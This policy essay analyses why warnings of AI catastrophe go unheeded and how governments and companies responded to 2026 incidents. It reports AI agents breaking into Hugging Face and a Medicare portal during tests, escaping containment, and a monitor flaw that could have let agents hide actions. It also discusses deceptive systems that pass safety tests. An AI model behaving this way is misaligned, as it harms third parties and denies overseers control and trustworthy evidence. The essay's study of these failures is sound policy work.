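Much of the disagreement comes from modest differences over separate steps. El Louadi lists three in the classic argument: an intelligence explosion, a superintelligence and lethal misalignment. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, should put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 51%. At 50% for each step the chance is 12.5%, and at 20% it is 0.8%. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also consider routes through harmful use by people, careless organisations and competition, and insist that each step needs its own evidence.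 If there were five independent routes with a 2% chance each, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be almost 10%, even though a critic would be right to call any one of them unlikely.

People also disagree about how to act on such numbers. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) contrasts Taleb, who would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster that threatens the whole system, with forecasters who try to catch real dangers without raising many false alarms. It argues that Taleb cannot justify such an extreme preference without some unstated judgement of how likely the disaster is. It also concedes that nobody knows how much training improves forecasts of very rare events.

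On present evidence, if an AI catastrophe happens, people will most likely have predicted that kind of catastrophe for decades, but described its mechanism only in broad terms and got its date wrong. Whether anyone would have "ignored" it depends on the mechanism, because different mechanisms strain the warning chain in different ways.

### A pandemic and a loss of control

Consider a group that uses AI to help create a pandemic virus, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control for good.

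| Step | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | AI companies, laboratory suppliers and police each hold fragments; hospitals see the first patients | Most evidence is in the developer's own records |
| Interpret | An attacker's questions can look like a student's | Dangerous behaviour can look like ability or a software fault |
| Pass on | Companies must tell one another or the authorities | Staff must reach executives, and executives must tell outsiders |
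| Believe | Officials have lived through a pandemic | Many officials know the danger only from films |
| Act | Refuse the order, investigate, then contain the disease | Pause or shut down, and perhaps lose ground to rivals |

The early steps of the pandemic resemble those of 11 September because the evidence is divided among organisations that have little reason to talk to each other. Suppose that one in a million users of an AI system is planning an attack, and that the company's monitors flag 99% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Only about one flagged user in a thousand is then an attacker, so the company can hardly report them all to the police. Suppose a supplier of genetic material also screens its orders, independently of the AI company, and flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of other people. If both flag the same person, the chance that he is an attacker is 47%, but neither company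 can calculate this from its own records.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the best place to stop a biological attack is where people buy and screen materials, because a conversation with a model often doesn't reveal the user's intent. The AI company's evidence still has some value, as the calculation shows. Clarke found another weakness when he discussed engineered biological weapons with Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the gene-editing method CRISPR. She was a recognised expert with plenty of data, but it was not at all clear whose job it was to act on her warning.

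If all this fails and the virus spreads, the remaining steps are the same as in any pandemic. Doctors can detect the disease, and masks and vaccines work whether or not someone made the virus on purpose. A late warning would still save many people, though fewer with each week of delay.

Before a loss of control, the evidence itself may be uninformative. If a deceptive system would pass a developer's tests as reliably as an honest one, repeated passes give the developer no information about which kind it is, just as further British warnings gave Stalin no new information. A developer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system is deceptive should still think so after five passes or five hundred. But if an honest system would always pass, a deceptive one would pass each test only half the time, and the tests are independent, five passes bring the chance below 1%. How much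 developers can learn from testing therefore depends largely on whether researchers can design tests that a deceptive system would find hard to pass, for instance by examining its internal workings instead of its answers.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower loss of control that could happen without an AI escaping or any decisive incident. People hand over more and more decisions to AI because it decides well, until they can no longer take them back. Tactical warning is hard to imagine here, since there is no attack whose timing could be predicted, and an official deciding when to raise the alarm might see little change from month to month.

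### Where the comparison with surprise attack breaks down

Before Pearl Harbor, Barbarossa and the two attacks on Israel, an enemy chose the time and hid his preparations. An AI catastrophe need not involve such an enemy. A careless company does not send false messages or choose a moment when others are off guard, which should make warning easier. The exceptions are an attacker who uses AI, who will hide his preparations like any other attacker, and a system that has learned to behave well only while people watch it. In the second case, the developers would face deception that no person had planned. Like Stalin, they would need evidence that would be unlikely if the innocent explanation were true.

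The developer also produces the danger and most of the evidence about it, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Everyone else therefore depends on the developer to interpret and report its records. American and British codebreakers could read some of their enemies' messages, but an official who wants to know what happened in a company's tests usually has to ask the company.

A larger difference is that experts dispute the threat itself. In 1941 nobody doubted that the German army existed or that it could cross a border. Stalin had to judge whether Hitler would give the order. With superintelligence, experts disagree about whether anyone can build it, whether it would be hostile in effect, and whether people could stop it. A minister who studies the arguments and sides with Narayanan and Kapoor may be wrong, but he has made a judgement on a contested question rather than ignored a warning. Clarke says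 that decision-makers who receive a warning usually ask which other experts agree. Distinguished experts disagree about superintelligence, so decision-makers who insist on consensus are in effect deciding to wait.

Governments have also learned from the surprises they suffered. The United States read Japan's plans better six months after Pearl Harbor, and Taiwan acted quickly in 2020 because it remembered SARS. Extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, and people who had permanently lost control could not carry out an inquiry's recommendations. These obstacles to learning apply only to the worst outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones, and point out that an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. The survivors of an AI-assisted pandemic that killed millions could still learn from it.

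## Whether smaller AI disasters would prompt action

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope that a smaller disaster, which they call a warning shot, will come first and frighten governments into acting. This would work only if the disaster happened while there was still time to respond and people drew the right conclusion from it.

In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) explained why he expected no clear signal that artificial general intelligence was close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If the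 three had decided independently, each with a 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

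Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but none that would settle the matter, because experts could always dispute what a new result meant. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a computer could play chess well without being clever at anything else. Even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran the first one. Yudkowsky once heard a panel of famous AI researchers agree that artificial general intelligence was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

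The essay's historical examples are selective. As he acknowledges, other experts who said that an invention was decades away were right. One reader replied that people leave when a fire alarm rings partly because they have practised doing so since childhood. People could practise for AI too, by agreeing in advance how they would respond to a particular result. The essay is mostly about when AGI will arrive, but a disaster with many victims could convince the public that AI was dangerous even if experts still disagreed about dates.

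### When an incident ends harmlessly

The writer Gwern's essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that people must infer, rather than observe, that an incident is a warning shot. They call an incident a disaster if it does serious harm, but can call it a minor bug if it does none. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The chatbot could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny, and Microsoft patched the behaviour without fixing the cause. Early attempts by AI to deceive or escape will probably look clumsy too, and each one makes the next less surprising.

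People can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a system's safeguards are equally likely to be weak or strong, and a dangerous incident becomes a disaster half the time if they are weak and 1% of the time if they are strong. Someone who considers only that an incident ended harmlessly should lower the chance that the safeguards are weak from 50% to 34%. Now suppose such incidents happen in 60% of years with weak safeguards and in 10% of years with strong ones. The incident's occurrence is then stronger evidence than its harmless ending, and the chance of weak safeguards rises to 75%. People who cite the Cold War's near misses as proof that nuclear war was never likely consider how the incidents ended but ignore the evidence that they happened at all.

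### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In August 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI listed eight conditions that a successful warning shot would have to meet. It must be likely to happen, and early enough for people to respond. It must be visceral, and sudden enough that people do not get used to it. It must be unexpected, because people have no reason to change their minds after an event they fully predicted. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right. It must cause a backlash against AI development instead of a demand for more AI, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

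The last condition depends more on political work done beforehand than on the disaster itself. The researchers applied the other seven conditions to several kinds of disaster, including these two.

| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Plausible | Yes; similar attacks have happened without AI |
| Timely | Doubtful, because governments would be busy with the disease | Probably |
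| Visceral | Yes | Yes, if it cuts off a service that people need |
| Sudden | Yes | Doubtful, because people may get used to attacks |
| Unexpected | Yes | Only if the damage or AI's part in it is exceptional |
| Attributed to AI | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | Doubtful | Doubtful |

A pandemic would get people's attention, but they might never learn that AI had contributed to it. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators would have to find the source of the virus and also show that its makers could not have made it without AI. The virus might contain no evidence of this. The AI company's records might contain some, but the attacker could have spread the work over several accounts or used a model that runs on a private computer. The company also might not have kept records of conversations that its safeguards failed to recognise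 as dangerous.

Even a disaster clearly linked to AI might not turn people against its development. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines companies replying that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. It also cites the response to COVID-19, which many people thought a laboratory accident might have started. Biosecurity experts had long worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 these experiments were still largely unrestricted around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding them.

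The response to an attack on infrastructure seems to depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on the attackers' technical skill or the physical damage. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little impression abroad. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers rushed to buy petrol, and the White House became involved. AI's part in such an attack might be easier to prove than in a pandemic, because AI agents can work at a speed that reveals their involvement. But a country under attack from a hostile state would be angry at that state, and would also want AI for its own defence. Anthropic cited the need for AI in defence to justify continuing to release its models after hackers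 had used one in 2025.

The list of eight conditions can make it look unlikely or likely that a disaster will prompt action, depending on how many disasters occur. If a disaster had an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition, it would have a 17% chance of meeting all eight. If ten such disasters happened, the chance that at least one met all eight would be 84%. The 84% figure is too optimistic if people get used to disasters, since each later one is then less likely to shock them. The 17% figure may be too pessimistic, because nobody has shown that a disaster must meet all eight conditions to prompt action.

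### Explanations and plans prepared in advance

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the public needs an explanation before the disaster. They imagine an AI that runs intensive care equipment and kills patients to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital at first blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

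By contrast, ChatGPT worked as a warning for some people in 2022. They had firmly believed that computers could not hold a conversation like that, so they knew at once they had been wrong. Experts were less prepared for evidence of deception. Many had said they would want to stop development if a model pretended to share its developers' aims. When experiments produced such behaviour, the experts argued about whether it was what they had meant.

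These campaigners give good advice when they recommend teaching people a general outlook instead of particular predictions, but someone who can fit any incident into a theory of AI danger learns nothing from the next one. Stalin made this mistake in 1941 when he dismissed warnings of a German invasion as a British plot. Explaining the theory in advance is more useful if campaigners also state which incidents would not count as evidence for it.

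A policy prepared in advance can also be the wrong one. The online supplement says that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq because some American officials already wanted to, even though that government had little to do with the attacks. It suggests that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them were ready.

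Another argument, also from August 2026, is that leaders may act without a disaster. Politicians could usually wait for accidents to happen before acting because those accidents killed other people, but a loss of control over AI could kill the politicians too. If they understood this, they would treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. Leaders understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

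Governments that understood the power of nuclear weapons still built thousands of them, which weakens the nuclear example. Fear for their own lives may have made leaders careful about using the weapons, but it also made them afraid to let a rival get ahead. The argument also assumes that leaders will first be convinced of the danger, and many of the earlier warnings failed to convince them. A reader objected that most people's beliefs come from emotion more than logic, though he thought that a vivid fictional scenario might have the same effect as a real disaster.

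### Attention after the Hugging Face attack

The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far. It was sudden, most of the public had not expected it, and OpenAI itself said its AI was responsible, so the source was clear, whereas a pandemic's would be in doubt. But the attack was not visceral, since no one is known to have been hurt.

The incident still got attention quickly. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all asked the industry to slow down. Governments did not rush to act, even though nobody needed to fear looking foolish for worrying about AI once the people building it said they were worried too. This counts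 against part of Yudkowsky's argument.

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown within days of CEOs calling for one. He complained that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*), and he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The first remark shows that he did not believe the warning. The second gives a reason not to act on it even if he did, since he sees AI as a contest with China. Persuading him that his own life was at stake might therefore not be enough, unless he also thought that China would slow down.

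Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. She wrote this two months after hundreds of AI agents had attacked another company. This illustrates Gwern's point, because the attack evidently did not count as the major incident people were waiting for.

Public concern was high by the midterm elections on 3 November, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills and water use. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites a poll in which 84% saw AI as a threat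 to American workers. These figures don't measure how many voters had heard of the Hugging Face attack or had it in mind.

### What the companies stopped, and for how long

The companies restrained themselves, but only briefly. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, announced at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

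These measures did not prevent the September escape, which happened on the 20th through a configuration error. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It did not announce this until 23 October, three weeks later.

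A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year, in which they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

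The pauses had some value, because OpenAI found and closed ways for the models to get out. But the company worked mainly on containment, and an agent that looks for a way out is a problem even if it finds none. The online supplement compares AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which lost three astronauts in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and they redesigned the craft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until it does so less often, without learning what went wrong inside it. The comparison fits the models' behaviour, but it is a little unfair as a description of OpenAI's network repairs, which are ordinary engineering.

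OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop, what to fix and when to start again. An 11-day pause does a company little harm, and these episodes don't show whether OpenAI would pause for a year if safety required it.

### Bills without a law

Congress produced many proposals. In September senators were negotiating a bill that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the elections as essentially gone. Other pending bills would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, or would ban the release of superintelligence.

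The bill that followed the Hugging Face attack most closely, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it would apply only to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The same accident could therefore happen again under the bill without the government having any new power to intervene. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

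Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a president who can shut down a model for safety can also shut one down because he dislikes what it says. It recommends a clear threshold and cites an Anthropic draft that defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold would make abuse harder, but it would also make it harder to act on a warning shot, because officials would have to argue from what the incident might have led to rather than from the harm it did.

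On 19 November Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. He can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if all of them voted together, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The eight conditions cover the disaster, the public's reaction and the available policy, but not whether the particular people whose consent a law needs would give it.

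Committee politics was another obstacle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. American intelligence agencies had resisted central control for similar reasons before 2001. However, more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a group to investigate AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond.

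By the start of December 2026, none of these federal bills had become law. The White House accord that company leaders signed in September was voluntary, and new state reporting laws did not give federal officials the power to stop a model.

The binding rules adopted that autumn dealt mostly with other problems. In November voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in other countries. This came less than three weeks after newspapers reported that the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips, had had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Many members of Congress had wanted tighter controls on chips before the scandal, and the rule suited a president who saw AI as a race with China. This supports the view that a shock is most likely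 to produce whatever response powerful people already want.

The Hugging Face attack may still lead to a law. Congress took more than three years after the 11 September attacks to reorganise American intelligence, and the members elected in November do not take their seats until January 2027. If they pass a law on AI safety, the attack's influence will be hard to judge, because their voters were also worried about jobs and electricity bills.

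## Who is responsible for warning about AI

Congress had passed no AI safety law by December 2026, so American officials depended largely on AI companies' willingness to report their own accidents. Some states and the European Union required reporting, but only for certain events and models. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the news took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

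### Who sees the evidence and who can act on it

An AI company usually sees the evidence first, because it controls the computers its models run on and keeps records of what happens on them. Outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research see what the company agrees to show them. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models for their governments, but companies take part voluntarily and neither body can delay a release.

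President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave American security agencies a larger role. It created a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate their search for software flaws. It also lets the government see a powerful new model up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. This scheme is voluntary too, though heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the companies as "voluntold".

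Seeing a model shortly before its release does not help if the model does harm while the company is still testing it, as in the attack on Hugging Face. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who were not passengers.

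Intelligence agencies mostly look abroad. An amendment proposed in June 2026 would create a Pentagon cell to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries towards artificial general intelligence (House Rules Committee, 2026). It might give useful strategic warning about China, but it would learn nothing about an accident at an American AI lab.

| Who | What they see | What they can order |
|---|---|---|
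| AI companies | Nearly all records, test results and staff concerns | A halt to their own test, training run or release |
| Outside evaluators | What the company shows them | Nothing |
| British and American AI institutes | Models that companies submit | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Incident reports, and documents it requests | Changes to a model on the EU market, or its withdrawal |
| California and New York | Incident reports | Nothing directly; they can sue for penalties |
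| American intelligence agencies | Foreign programmes, and some models before release | Nothing, in the case of an American company's model |

### Duties and deadlines

Europe has the strongest regulator on this list. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a voluntary code of practice, companies have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement.

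These duties apply once a company places a model on the EU market. The Next Web pointed out that they may therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says that a research model it never released was mainly responsible. OpenAI had also used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, so European officials could argue that the duties applied to that model if OpenAI was selling it in Europe. The Act's preamble also limits the exemption for internal use to cases that don't affect individuals' rights. But a company with a dangerous unreleased model could reasonably conclude that it need not tell the EU anything until it decides to sell the model.

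California's SB 53 has no such gap, since it covers models that a developer has trained but not released. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The largest developers must also regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue.

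California's definition of an incident has gaps. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another organisation's servers and hurts nobody may not count under either rule. In November, Governor Newsom presented a plan that would extend disclosure to loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

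New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The deadline is tight for a company that must work out what an agent did across thousands of records, but the company can file a short first report and correct it later.

### The Medicare break-in

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages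 that the government gave to parliament in November.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the country's cyber intelligence agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

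OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and another 29 to report it, counting by Australian dates, and the Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister. The harm seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records and the portal held aggregate statistics. But the flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent first used it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

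OpenAI told reporters that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explains why a full account took time, but not why OpenAI could not write in August that a server had a flaw and promise the details later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected to the use of a public inbox. He said Sam Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that her side could manage the inbox better. The inbox also received hoaxes, so staff had to tell them apart from a message about an AI agent that had broken in by itself.

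Once staff had read OpenAI's email, they treated the problem as the "security vulnerability" it described. They confirmed it, rated its impact as low and began repairing it, which was sensible for an ordinary software flaw. On 19 September one of Gallagher's staff asked whether anyone had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that nobody had, because staff had first focused on checking and fixing the problem. OpenAI's own responders had made a similar mistake in July.

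Both sides also had reasons to keep quiet. The security chief told the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, with six incidents (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The Medicare case was not among them. Under the framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six or twelve business days, but cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track" with no fixed date. Publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it would help attackers, which is a good reason to delay telling the public but not the owner.

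The American state laws would have helped less than one might expect from their deadlines. California's 15-day deadline would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, and New York's 72-hour deadline by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which made up more than half of the total delay. The report would also have gone to officials in Sacramento or Albany, who might not have thought to call Canberra. And a deadline that runs from discovery gives a company a reason not to search its old records, so OpenAI deserves some credit for searching them.

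### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board-level oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as a commitment to self-police. A company that breaks the accord faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty.

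Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI. He put it under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a post created in the 2004 reform. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and had been director for two months. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI.

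At that meeting, its members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took on building a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. Clayton and the national cyber director would run a working group on the accord. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026), relaying Reuters, says the Force was to look for improvements agencies could make under their existing authority.

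The Force first acted before that meeting. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The Force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". This was the right message a month after the Medicare email, but no law defined or punished a delay. The Force itself cannot fine a company or stop a model, though some of its leaders have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission and can investigate companies that mislead consumers.

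According to the public record up to early December, the Force had a charter, a warning to companies, a commissioned report and a plan for a reporting system. It would be unfair to call this a failure ten weeks before its deadline. In November, outages disrupted flights, email and bank accounts. Officials said the causes were separate technical failures, but members of Congress were sceptical. A working system of incident reports, which the Force still seemed to lack, could help to determine whether AI had played any part.

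The Force also has two aims that can conflict. Trump told it to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*. An official who thought this would not welcome a report that a leading model was unsafe.

The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its duties, which include acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force's founding memorandum concentrates on foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraud. A company that accidentally loses control of its own agents fits none of these well, though "other unlawful conduct" might cover it.

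### A channel between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). The White House gave no starting date. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that the two governments were establishing the channel, according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

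Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an incident that OpenAI has not reported to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country might be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many messages about minor events, but if the threshold is high, the first message either government receives will probably arrive during a crisis.

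The recipient also has to believe the message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American AI agent damages a Chinese power grid and Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington did it on purpose. Washington would say it was an accident in either case, so its saying so should leave Beijing's estimate at 30%. Now suppose Washington also hands over the agent's records and the means of stopping it. If it would do this nine times in ten after an accident but only one time in ten after a deliberate attack, Beijing's estimate should fall to about 4.5%. So the channel needs rules on what evidence goes with a warning. Such rules will be hard to arrange, because the records that prove an accident could also reveal how the model works.

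### Five intelligence reforms applied to AI

After 2001, American reformers wanted one official in charge, and Clayton's Force is the nearest AI equivalent. The Medicare case supports having one person in charge. Albanese's government responded with a taskforce that draws on six bodies, and in September any of them could have assumed that another was handling the matter. Divided responsibility also helped the man who tried to bomb an airliner in 2009 to board his flight.

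A single official or agency responsible for warning is likely to fail because it has too many other duties. Clayton, for example, also supervises every American intelligence agency and has to help the country stay ahead in AI. Everyone else might also adopt its mistakes, as they did Aman's in 1973. A separate office might work better if it had no stake in whether American companies were winning and its only job were to log each report, tell whoever is affected and keep the case open until someone resolves it.

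Compulsory sharing has attracted the most proposals. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026, in *Lawfare*) argues that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. It attributes the recent escapes to badly built test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented. If that is right, reports would help quickly, because one company could check for the mistake another had just made. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures could show that a company's models are rapidly taking over its research, which outsiders would want to know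 and incident reports would miss if there had been no accident.

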